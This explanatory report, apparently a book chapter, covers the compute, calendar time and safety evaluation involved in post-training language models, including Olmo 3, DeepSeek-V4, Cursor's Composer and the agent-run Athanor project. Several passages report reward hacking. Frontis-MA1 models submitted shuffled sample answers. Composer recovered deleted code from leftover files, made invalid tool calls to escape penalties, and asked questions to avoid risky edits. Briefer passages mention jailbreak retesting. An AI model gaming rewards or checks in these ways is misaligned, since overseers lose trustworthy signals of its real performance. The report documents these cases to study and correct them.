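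A similar search for DPO needed only about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run, but it stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. The final reinforcement learning took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to further stability problems.

On these rounded figures, breakdowns may have taken up about two of the nine days. Doubling the speed of reinforcement learning would have saved two and a half days, so a more reliable cluster would have helped nearly as much.

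The calendar starts after the recipe was complete. The team developed the recipe on models with seven billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the larger model. The team reused the smaller model's mixture of reinforcement learning problems because it lacked the time and compute to search for a better one.

The team also did not have to wait for human preference data. Other developers' models, including DeepSeek-R1, generated most of the reasoning examples for SFT. For DPO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the preferred answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model generated the rejected ones.

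### Three more weeks for Olmo 3.1

After the first release, the team extended its best reinforcement learning run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, with more passes over the same problems. The extension took the run from 750 training steps to 2,300. Ai2 announced the result as Olmo 3.1 on 12 December 2025.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Olmo 3, 750 steps | Olmo 3.1, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
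| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Unfamiliar kinds of precise instruction (IFBench) | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| General chat, judged by a model (AlpacaEval) | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The mathematics score rose faster per step during the extension than before it, although reinforcement learning gains often shrink as a run goes on. The team stopped because compute was limited, while performance was still improving. The five days in the calendar therefore cover only the run behind the first release, and the model could have benefited from much more training.

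The safety score rose by almost 15 points during the extension, although the training problems covered only mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. The chat score fell by five points over the same steps. A developer who extends a run to correct one weakness therefore has to test for new ones before release, even if the training data hasn't changed.

The choice of problems affects this risk. When the team trained a seven-billion-parameter model only on problems that required following precise instructions, its chat score fell as its instruction score rose. Training on a mixture of all four categories of problems gave similar instruction scores and kept the chat score high. The mixture evidently didn't prevent the chat score from falling in the much longer run on the larger model.

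### Shorter runs through faster generation

For the larger Think model's reinforcement learning, Ai2 used 64 GPUs for training and 160 for generating answers. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and training had to wait for them, as it did in other reasoning runs that year. In one of Ai2's main runs, a step took 1,000 seconds on average, and the training GPUs worked for only 125 of them.

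By those figures, the training GPUs in that run were idle for nearly 88% of the time. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues report that the training GPUs spent 75% of the time waiting for data, and Morrison and colleagues give about the same figure. Power use supports this, since the training GPUs drew between 130 and 220 watts each, while those generating answers drew about 600.

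Ai2's engineers changed how the system generated answers rather than adding GPUs, which would not have removed the wait for the longest answers. They measured the effect of each change on two eight-GPU machines, one for training and the other for generation.

| Software | Tokens processed per second |
|---|---|
| System used for the previous model, OLMo 2 | 881 |
| With continuous batching | 975 |
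| With better threading as well | 1,358 |
| With weight updates during generation as well | 2,949 |

The team calculated that generating without continuous batching would have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute, because the average answer was less than half the maximum length. But adding continuous batching made the system only 11% faster in this test. An early version was slower than the old method until the engineers added a process that kept the queue of new prompts full. Updating the weights during generation produced the largest gain.

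The original reinforcement learning run for the seven-billion-parameter Think model took about 15 days. The team repeated it with the newer software and reached similar performance in six days.

The faster software also shortened experiments. To judge a set of training problems, the team typically trained on that set alone and watched the results over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. Such a test would take about five to 11 days at the pace of the 15-day run, which had 1,400 steps, and about two to four days at the pace of the six-day run. A series of five tests, each designed using the results of the one before, would take 27 to 54 days with the old software and 11 to 21 with the new.

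Models that write shorter answers need far less post-training compute. Excluding an SFT stage that both versions shared, post-training took about 97,000 GPU-hours for the 32-billion-parameter Think model and about 7,100 for the Instruct model. Morrison and colleagues attribute the gap to longer reasoning and more training steps. Training away a fault may therefore take much less compute in a model that answers directly than in a reasoning model of the same size.

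### The experiments before the final runs

Morrison and colleagues separate the compute used for final runs from the compute used for development. Their figures combine both sizes of Olmo 3 and the Think and Instruct versions. The table adds together the GPUs that trained the models and those that generated answers during reinforcement learning.

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
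|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 299,635 | 21,293 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 67,269 | 1,947 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,412,630 | 115,142 | 91.8% |
| All post-training | 1,779,534 | 138,382 | 92.2% |

All the post-training would take 72 days, and the final runs under six, if the compute were spread evenly over 1,024 GPUs. The actual work did not follow a 72-day schedule. For example, some experiments may have overlapped with pretraining.

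GPU-hours and days can differ so much because runs can happen in parallel. The team did four SFT runs side by side and merged only two of the resulting models, and Morrison and colleagues count only those two as final runs. The other two used about 18,000 GPU-hours but added nothing to the elapsed time.

Reinforcement learning experiments are harder to fit into a short period. Their development compute would be enough for about 50 runs like the original 15-day run, if each used 72 GPUs. Those runs would take two years if done one at a time. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs could run 14 at once and finish them all in about two months. With 3,600 GPUs, all 50 could finish in 15 days, but the researchers couldn't use any run's results to plan the others.

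The team kept many experiments small to save compute. For SFT, it started with 100,000 examples and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time, to see what each source contributed. The final dataset had more than two million examples. For DPO, it compared mixtures of prompts using short answers without reasoning, then generated the much longer reasoning answers only for the three best mixtures. Full searches would have taken too much compute for reinforcement learning, so the team tested changes to the algorithm mainly on mathematics.

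Some experiments ruled out an approach that had looked promising. When the team continued SFT on a partly trained seven-billion-parameter model, using answers from the stronger Qwen model, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same answers with much worse ones and used DPO, the score rose to 72.9. The final recipe needed only the DPO run, but the team had to try both methods to find that out.

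Evaluating experiments took 10% to 20% of the compute while the team was developing the recipe on seven-billion-parameter models. Reasoning models write long answers to test questions, and their scores vary by chance. On difficult science questions, repeated tests of the same model had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a one-point gain from a new dataset could easily be luck. For competition mathematics, the team collected 32 answers to every problem to steady the average.

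Across all stages of Olmo 3, including pretraining, development used 82.2% of the GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues compare this with about 50% for earlier models in a project that focused on pretraining. They attribute the increase to the added stages, which each need their own experiments. That can't be the whole explanation, because development used 68.5% of the compute even in pretraining. Post-training used only about a quarter of all development compute, and the rest went to pretraining and the subsequent training on selected data and long documents.

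Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 56 days cost $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. At the same rate, the 8.34 million GPU-hours for the whole model family would cost about $16.7 million. That figure excludes 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with different processors, where Ai2 generated training data and filtered problems.

A developer who only wants to correct a fault can reuse much of this work. In the missing contract example, the team could add suitable conversations to the SFT data and repeat the final sequence with its existing settings. For Olmo 3, that sequence took nine days. The team could instead continue training the finished model, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3.1, and avoid repeating SFT and DPO. But if the new data made another behaviour worse, the team would need more experiments, and the time would depend on how many it had to run one after another.

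### Checking the GPU-hours against the calendar

The two accounts of Olmo 3 agree closely on SFT. Morrison and colleagues report 9,015 GPU-hours for one of the larger model's final SFT runs, which is about 35 hours on 256 GPUs, compared with 36 hours in the calendar.

The figures for reinforcement learning don't obviously agree. For the larger Think model, Morrison and colleagues count 27,400 GPU-hours for training and 68,500 for generation, or 95,900 in total. With 64 GPUs for training and 160 for generation, each would take 428 hours, or nearly 18 days, but the original run took five days.

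The figure probably describes the extension that produced Olmo 3.1. At 1,000 seconds each, the extension's 1,550 steps would take 17.9 days. Interruptions could account for the other three days of the 21, though neither paper confirms this. The match could also be a coincidence, since the pace clearly varied. At 1,000 seconds a step, the original 750 steps would have taken almost nine days instead of five.

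If the GPU-hours cover only the extension, the total for final runs omits the original run. Five days on 224 GPUs would add about 27,000 GPU-hours. Moving that amount from development to final runs would raise their share of post-training compute from 7.8% to 9.3%, which is still small.

The figures for the seven-billion-parameter Think model show a similar mismatch. Its 15-day run on 72 GPUs would have used about 26,000 GPU-hours, but Morrison and colleagues list 9,760. That is much closer to the six-day repeat, which would have used about 10,400 GPU-hours on the same number of GPUs. The split between final runs and development therefore depends partly on which run the researchers counted as final.

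### Other companies, and how far Olmo 3 is a guide

Commercial developers also appear to spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final-run share for three companies. The table compares these estimates with the figure for Olmo 3. Every row includes pretraining.

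| Developer | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, second half of 2024 and first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Ai2, Olmo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese company, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of each published model, the likely price of a GPU-hour and how efficiently the processors worked. They compared each company's spending over one year with the models it released over a year that began and ended one quarter later, because companies pay for much of the research before a model comes out.

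These estimates are rough. One MiniMax video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated final-run cost. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (plausible range 6.4% to 23.5%). The company figures also include basic research and synthetic data, while the Olmo 3 figure leaves out data generation. If the energy used to generate Ai2's data is included, the final runs account for about 16% of the total.

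Companies behind the leaders might need fewer experiments, because they can copy methods that already work. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. According to Epoch AI, which published their analysis, both companies still had to pay for experiments despite borrowing ideas. Ai2 also borrowed heavily from other developers' models and methods, and still spent more than four fifths of its GPU-hours on development.

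The comparison supports the general finding that experiments use far more compute than final runs. It isn't direct evidence about post-training at the three companies, because Denain and Wu don't separate post-training from pretraining. OpenAI's figure is also for 2024, before the long reinforcement learning runs of 2025.

The nine days are a poor guide to how long post-training a frontier model takes. A large company has many more processors and can run more experiments at once, but its model is bigger, and its final run may last much longer than five days. It may also have no stronger model to copy reasoning examples from. Ai2's calendar also ends with the evaluation of a checkpoint, before any decision on release.

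## Agent training, parallel specialists and frequent updates, 2026

Reinforcement learning took more than half of Olmo 3's nine days, even though the model mostly worked on problems it could answer in a single reply. In 2026, developers increasingly trained models as agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line or a web search. These tasks can run for minutes or hours, which made training steps longer. Developers saved time by training specialist models in parallel, updating a model from live use, and letting AI agents run experiments.

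### Waiting for programs to run

*Frontis-MA1* (2026), a paper from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, reports how much slow tasks delay reinforcement learning. The team trained models with 30 billion and 35 billion parameters to do machine learning engineering. Each model receives a dataset and a goal, such as detecting brain tumours in scans, and writes a program that trains a small predictor. The training system runs the program in an isolated sandbox and scores the predictor's output against hidden answers.

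The programs' running times vary widely. One logged program was allowed an hour but crashed after 12 seconds. Each training step used 256 programs, 16 for each of 16 prompts. Synchronous training waits for the slowest of the 256, while the asynchronous version uses each group of 16 as soon as it is complete. The team compared the two over 40 matched steps.

| Training | Average step | 40 steps | 500 steps at the same pace |
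|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 97.0 minutes | 65 hours | 34 days |
| Asynchronous | 50.8 minutes | 34 hours | 18 days |

Even the asynchronous steps were slow compared with those of INTELLECT-3. That model was much larger, and its steps took about 25 minutes with 16 times as many answers. The two projects used different hardware, but most of the delay in the newer one came from running the programs, so generating them faster would have saved little time.

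In two runs that the team checked, the model practised every task about equally often, although asynchronous training could have favoured easy tasks because programs that finish or crash quickly return sooner. The time saved depends on how much the running times vary, so it will differ elsewhere.

Long rollouts are also more likely to be interrupted. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's successor to V3.2, describes a cluster that can stop any job to make room for a more urgent one. Restarting unfinished answers from the beginning would waste time and distort the training. Short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model would train on too many of them and learn to write less. DeepSeek instead saves each token as the model writes it and resumes from the last one saved. It also logs every command the model runs and its result, so a resumed task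 doesn't have to repeat them.

Another way to save time is to train the model to finish sooner. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, does this with its own coding model, Composer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the penalty that lowers a rollout's reward as the model does more work:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

x combines the numbers of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With the invented values k = 1 and q = 0.5, raising x from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the penalty, but raising it from 96 to 99 adds only 0.3. This trains the model to be quick with easy requests while still letting it spend a long time on hard ones. The model also learned to make several tool calls at once, which should shorten training rollouts as well as the user's wait.

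### Building and checking the tasks

Agent training needs many tasks, and each one needs files, tools and a way to score the result. Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same prompt twice, so a longer run required more tasks. Ai2, by contrast, had extended Olmo 3's training by repeating the same problems.

The Frontis-MA1 team collected 5,758 tasks. It chose 156 by hand and produced the rest automatically from datasets and competitions on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. For a competition, the pipeline works as follows:

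1. It downloads the data and writes a description of the task.
2. It writes a program that sets part of the data aside as a hidden test, and runs it.
3. It writes a scoring program and tries it on a sample answer.
4. If a step fails, it uses the error message to try again, and drops the task if it still can't produce a working version.
5. A language model rates the finished task for validity, difficulty and data quality, and the team keeps only those with the top recommendation.

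The supplier Mechanize expects one good task a week from a software engineer. At that rate, 20 engineers would need more than five years to produce 5,758 tasks. The automatic tasks are much more uniform, though. In about 87% of them, the model has to predict a category or a number.

Automatic tasks can also contain unintended shortcuts. In early experiments on hard tasks, some Frontis-MA1 models shuffled the sample answer at random and submitted it. The team added a step in which OpenAI's o3-mini checks each program before it runs. A program that fails receives a reward of −0.5 and is not run, which saves sandbox time.

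Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more elaborate shortcuts. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, partly because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems and needed harder ones. For some tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, Composer has to rewrite it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Composer once worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file, and another time it reconstructed a missing interface from compiled Java files. Cursor found both shortcuts using AI-based monitoring tools and concluded that large-scale reinforcement learning requires increasing care.

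### How DeepSeek merges its specialists

Individual training steps became slower, but developers could run more of the training in parallel. For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist went through SFT and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek then used on-policy distillation to merge more than ten of these models into one, replacing the mixed reinforcement learning stage of V3.2.

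The general model, called the student, writes an answer, and the specialist for that kind of prompt calculates the probability of every possible next token at each point in it. Training reduces the error

error = sum over the specialists of (weight × KL divergence of the student from that specialist)

In the missing contract example, suppose the student begins its reply with "The" 80% of the time, which leads to an invented summary, and with "No" 20% of the time, which leads to "No file is attached". The specialist gives these words 10% and 90%. The KL divergence at this token is

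0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) ≈ 1.36

The loss falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the specialist's. The student gets a target for every token, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives a single reward for a whole answer. Because the student wrote the answer, the targets cover mistakes it makes itself.

A version of the method that uses fewer resources compares probabilities only for the token the student chose. DeepSeek found that this gave noisy updates and often made training unstable, so it compares probabilities across the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing all these probabilities for every specialist would take too much space, so the system stores a compact intermediate result and recalculates the probabilities when needed.

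DeepSeek also reduced the human labelling for tasks that a simple program can't check. The model being trained judges answers against a rubric, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its writing. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this requires only a small set of human annotations. A model that judges its own work may repeat its mistakes, as Meta's experience with Llama 3's code had already suggested.

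### Correcting one domain

When specialists are separate, a developer can retrain only the one with a fault and then repeat the merge. This saves a lot of compute but not necessarily much time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has ten specialists, each takes six days to train, and merging takes two. If the specialists train in parallel, retraining one and repeating the merge takes eight days, the same as retraining all ten.

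| Work | Specialist training | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten specialists one after another, then the merge | 60 days' work | 62 days |
| All ten in parallel, then the merge | 60 days' work | 8 days |
| One corrected specialist, then the merge | 6 days' work | 8 days |

Retraining one specialist takes a tenth of the work of retraining all ten, but both take eight days because the ten can train at the same time. The developer could save time by training the existing specialist further instead of starting over, if a day or two of extra training removed the fault. It could also speed up the run, up to a point, by using the nine idle sets of processors.

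Some faults can appear in several domains. An assistant that invents the contents of a missing contract may also invent the contents of a missing spreadsheet or source file, and different specialists could handle those requests. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, so the same fault could occur in several of them. If the developer corrects only one specialist, the student may keep learning the fault from the others.

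Cursor used a narrower form of on-policy distillation for Composer 2.5 to correct individual mistakes in long rollouts. A rollout can contain hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist has little effect on the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint just before the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the hint, for that turn only.

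A developer could insert the hint "no file is attached" at the point where the assistant starts to summarise a contract. This wouldn't require new human comparisons or a new specialist. Cursor applied the method to several behaviours, including coding style and communication, but doesn't report how long the corrections took.

### What specialising and merging can damage

Training on a narrow set of tasks can damage behaviour that the rewards don't cover. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Gnani.AI, an Indian company whose model handles English and eight Indian languages. Reinforcement learning on four kinds of checkable task improved the model's mathematics, science and instruction-following, but the rewards didn't require answers in the user's language. On one set of questions about texts in Indian languages, the share of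 answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

The model could probably still read the languages. When it answered in the right script, it was correct about twice as often as before, though it may have used the right script mainly on easier questions. In a separate experiment, the team added a reward for using the right language, and the model went back to doing so. That version gained 14.6 points on tests in Indian languages, compared with 5.2 for the released model, but its English results fell by 5.4 points instead of 1.7.

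In another experiment, Raj and colleagues trained the model on scores from an AI judge, which weakened some of its other abilities. Distillation restored 81% of what the model had lost and kept most of the gains, but a developer would still have to find out what the model had not recovered.

DeepSeek claims that on-policy distillation largely avoids the performance losses common with mixed reinforcement learning and with merging models' weights. Small experiments in *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show that the effects of weight merging are hard to predict. Averaging two equally strong models with different training histories raised the average score by two to three points. Merging in a weaker model that had learned from other data lowered the score on logic puzzles. When the researchers' system moved a merged model further from its pretrained starting point, it got better at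 logic and worse at knowledge questions.

A developer who corrects one specialist has to test the merged model in every domain, so evaluation may take as long as it would after retraining all the specialists.

### A new Composer checkpoint every five hours

Cursor also trains Composer on what its users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release an improved checkpoint as often as every five hours. The tutorial site Daily Dose of Data Science dates the paper to March 2026.

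In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current checkpoint. It derives rewards from users' reactions, such as keeping an edit or sending a dissatisfied reply. Cursor then updates the model's weights and tests the new checkpoint for significant regressions. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from the work of Cursor's engineers. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with seven to ten in two widely used public tests. Cursor has to keep rewriting the set as its users' requests change. The tasks in the third version involve more than twice as many files and lines as those in the first.

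The short cycle also makes the training data more useful. Almost all the conversations come from the model about to be updated, so Cursor largely avoids learning from an older model's answers. But users' reactions are noisy and each update needs many of them, so a company with few users couldn't copy this schedule.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the updated model, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the user's code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them for its own product without margins of error.

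Five hours is only part of the post-training cycle, because the frequent updates adjust a model that has already been through several training stages. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor continued its pretraining on code, ran a short SFT stage and then used reinforcement learning on simulated tasks.

The interval also depends on how quickly users respond. Users can accept or ignore suggestions from Cursor's earlier Tab model, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect data for the next step. Users usually react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. A five-hour cycle would then miss many reactions, although each would be more informative because it would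 cover a complete piece of work.

### Faults that live training introduced

Training on live use gave Composer new faults as well as improvements. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no negative reward. Cursor corrected this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

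Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a bad score by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Some of these questions were reasonable, but the share of replies with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because real users complain when a model doesn't do its job. This works for faults that users can see. Someone who forgot to attach a contract may notice that the model invented the summary, but a user who asks about a long document may miss a wrong answer. If that user accepts it, the reward could strengthen the fault.

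Cursor can train, test and release an update in as little as five hours after changing a reward. Before that, it has to notice the fault and find its cause, and one small update may not remove the fault. If a behaviour took six updates to change, at five hours each, the updates would take 30 hours. Cursor doesn't say how long it took to correct either fault.

Cursor has also corrected faults in the middle of an ordinary training run. During reinforcement learning, Composer 2 started writing long passages of reasoning in code comments. At another point, it used none of its tools except the command line. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor occasionally adds a reward to a run when it sees such behaviour. This avoids restarting the run, but works only if the fault appears during training.

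### Experiments run by AI agents

Experiments used most of the compute for Olmo 3's post-training, and people had to read the results of each one before planning the next. Athanor, a system from ByteDance and three American universities, uses AI agents to do this work. Zhou and colleagues gave eight GPUs to each of four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and told them to improve a pretrained four-billion-parameter Qwen model. The agents worked for 104 hours.

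The agents chose the training data, wrote programs and decided which experiments to run. Athanor ran the jobs, stored the checkpoints and sent each result to the agent as soon as it was ready, so an agent could have several experiments running at once. The agents couldn't change the scoring program or use a stronger model to generate training data, though stronger models had generated much of the public data they used.

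The agents worked to raise the average score on six tasks. Zhou and colleagues also kept a second set of tests that they didn't tell the agents about.

| Model | Known tests | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Qwen model | 15.9 | 9.2 |
| The agents' model | 67.3 | 48.2 |
| Alibaba's own assistant version | 66.5 | 47.9 |

The last two models differ only within the margin of error. In a separate measurement under the limits the agents worked with, the agents' model was weaker at mathematics and logic, but its high score on multi-step tasks made up for this. Alibaba's reasoning versions of the same model did better still. Zhou and colleagues ran only one such project and didn't have a human team attempt the same task.

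### Where the 104 hours went

The 32 GPUs were available for 3,315 GPU-hours in total, after short outages.

| Use | Share of available GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Training | 54% |
| Evaluation | 22% |
| Generating answers for later fine-tuning | 17% |
| No job running | 7% |

Reinforcement learning made up most of the training share and took 40% of all the available hours. Evaluation took a slightly larger share than in the development of Olmo 3's smaller models. One reason is that the agents learned not to rely on a single test. They re-evaluated 23 promising checkpoints, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

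The agents spent about 87% of their time waiting for jobs to finish. They worked for about 9% of it, and less than half of that work was reasoning about results and plans. A typical turn of work lasted four seconds, while a reinforcement learning job took 1.6 hours and a full evaluation took 26 minutes. A job and its evaluation took about two hours, so an agent that ran these pairs one after another could have completed about 50 during the project.

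Less than 1% of the GPU-hours were spent idle waiting for an agent to decide something, so a faster agent would have saved almost nothing. Faster training or evaluation would have helped much more. Within the jobs, 155 GPU-hours were largely wasted while batches waited for their longest answers to finish, and starting jobs took another 90.

With a human team, the waits between jobs would probably be longer, since the result of a job that ends at midnight may go unread until morning. Automation can remove that delay but not the two hours of computing. Each job would take longer on a much larger model, so the agents' share of the time would be even smaller.

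The project cost about $11,800, and the agents themselves accounted for only 9% of that. The best score reached 60 within the first day, and the last six points took most of the remaining three days and about $8,000. All four agents had chosen the same main dataset within the first hour, and more agents of the same kind might have done the same. By the end, the four were mostly merging and refining variants of one model.

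### A correction in about 12 hours

One agent found and corrected a fault in its first fine-tuned model. Ten hours into the project, it examined the model's answers that had been cut off at the length limit. On the coding test, 331 of the 351 cut-off answers had got stuck repeating themselves.

The agent first tried ordinary reinforcement learning and stopped after 25 steps because the fault hadn't changed. During training, the model chose its tokens with some randomness, and answers produced that way rarely get stuck. In most of the tests, it always chose the most probable token and often got stuck. Training therefore had almost no chance to penalise the fault.

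The agent then changed the training so that a quarter of the answers were written as in the tests. By hour 15, the number of repeating answers in a small check had fallen from 86 to 18. A full evaluation some time between hours 16 and 22 gave an average score of 57.3, up from 49.7. The agent had also replaced the training problems, which may account for part of the gain. The other three agents adopted the change to the answers within six hours of its first use.

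Diagnosis, a failed attempt, a new method and its evaluation took 12 hours at most. The model was small, and nobody had to approve its release or deliver it to users. The fault was also easy to count, because a program can recognise repeated text.

The agents were less careful about errors that were harder to detect. They read samples of their training data and removed examples with the wrong format or length, but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. One agent noted that some reference answers looked like noise and planned a filter to remove them, but never ran it. If a developer used agents like these to correct invented summaries, someone would have to check the new training examples for the same problem.

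## Safety evaluation and the decision to release, 2023 to 2026

The agents in the Athanor project could adopt a corrected model as soon as its scores were good enough, because nobody outside the project used it. A commercial developer also has to check the corrected model for other faults and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Between 2023 and 2025, the time some testers had for these checks fell from months to days. In 2026, safety work began to delay training runs as well as releases, when OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their training to improve safeguards.

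### From a candidate checkpoint to a release

Automated tests usually come first because they are easy to repeat. Programs or other models send the candidate model thousands of prompts and score its answers.

Expert red-teamers then try to provoke harmful behaviour that no existing test covers. The developer can turn their successful attempts into automated tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes retesting the model on every jailbreak the company had found in earlier testing. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse.) OpenAI was also running a new round of red-teaming.

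Dangerous-capability tests measure how much harm a model could do, for instance in cyberattacks, if someone misused it or its safeguards failed. OpenAI used automated benchmarks and expert assessments to decide whether Astra had reached "Critical", the highest risk level in its Preparedness Framework for severe risks. Astra scored 100% on one cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 software flaws made public more recently. A developer may therefore have to spend part of the testing period writing new tests.

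Outside evaluators, such as government institutes and independent research groups, then repeat or extend this work, and they need time to prepare. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify their test environment before every evaluation and to confirm that each task can be solved. Part of this preparation uses the model under test, so partners can't finish it before they have access.

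Finally, senior staff review the results and decide whether to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

A model may go through several reviews before the public can use it. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before external release. For Astra, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. (Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer and users intend.)

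The release can also happen in steps. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received Astra on 3 September, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI restricted the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers.

### Which tests can start early

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, explains that developers' safety policies generally call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. Much of the work can start on earlier checkpoints, but each step requires some work on the final one.

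| Step | Work on earlier checkpoints | Work on the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Find faults while training continues | Repeat the full set |
| Expert red-teaming | Search for new kinds of fault | Replay known attacks and search again |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Build the tests and get an early warning | Repeat if later training could have added capability |
| Outside evaluation | Set up tools and study the model | Confirm the main findings |
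| Review | Agree on the standard for release | Judge the results |

Developers have to repeat tests because later training can worsen results that were good at an earlier checkpoint, as it did with Tülu 3's safety scores. Changes outside the model can also make retesting necessary. Commercial systems often include filters that check requests and answers, and a new filter can block harmless requests even if the model's weights stay the same.

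Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts all testing on the final checkpoint. Automated tests take 2 days. Red-teaming then takes 10 days while outside evaluators work for 15, and the review after that takes 3. Because red-teaming and outside evaluation overlap, the total is 20 days. If testing earlier checkpoints cuts the final red-teaming to 3 days and the outside evaluation to 4, the total falls to 9 days.

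If the model fails on the last day of a nine-day round of final tests and needs five days of new training, repeating the tests brings the total to 23 days. Testing earlier can make such a failure less likely, which may save more time than shortening the final tests.

### Seven months for GPT-4, days for some testers of o3

OpenAI finished training the original GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The model's system card, a document about its risks, describes work with more than 50 outside experts during that period. OpenAI also continued to improve the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it, so the seven months included a good deal of post-training, although the newsletter mtslive calls them a delay for alignment testing.

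Outside evaluators did not always test the released model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, had access only to earlier versions. The final version could handle longer texts, which removed one limit on what the earlier versions could do.

In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with several months previously. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

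OpenAI replied that it had made evaluation more efficient, partly through automated tests. A former employee also criticised the practice of testing one version and releasing another. The company said the checkpoints it had tested were "basically identical" to the released models.

METR had access to an early version of o3 about three weeks before the release, and said it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time. The British and American AI safety institutes had expressed a similar reservation in December 2024 about their tests of o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Their time and resources had been limited, and they thought that more of both could have broadened their findings.

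| Model | Time | Period measured |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about seven months | From the end of initial training to release |
| o3 | less than a week | Access for some testers |
| o3 | about three weeks | From METR's first access to release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27 days | From OpenAI's finding that it might be "Critical" to release |

The periods measure different things, so they don't show that testing as a whole shrank from seven months to a week. The 27 days for Astra run from 7 August to 3 September 2026 and exclude earlier tests. In August, OpenAI announced plans for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model's capabilities, without specifying how long they would have.

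### Twenty business days in the EU's code

Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the code commit to giving evaluation teams adequate time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most of the serious risks and test methods.

That is four weeks, slightly longer than METR had with o3 and far longer than the shortest periods in Criddle's report. However, it is an example, not a fixed minimum. Under the wording, a developer can apparently also count work on an earlier checkpoint, so a 20-day evaluation may not delay the release by 20 days.

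The European rules are also aimed mainly at released models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company complies with the EU's AI Act and a California law on frontier models, applies to models deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened before release, while models were being trained or tested.

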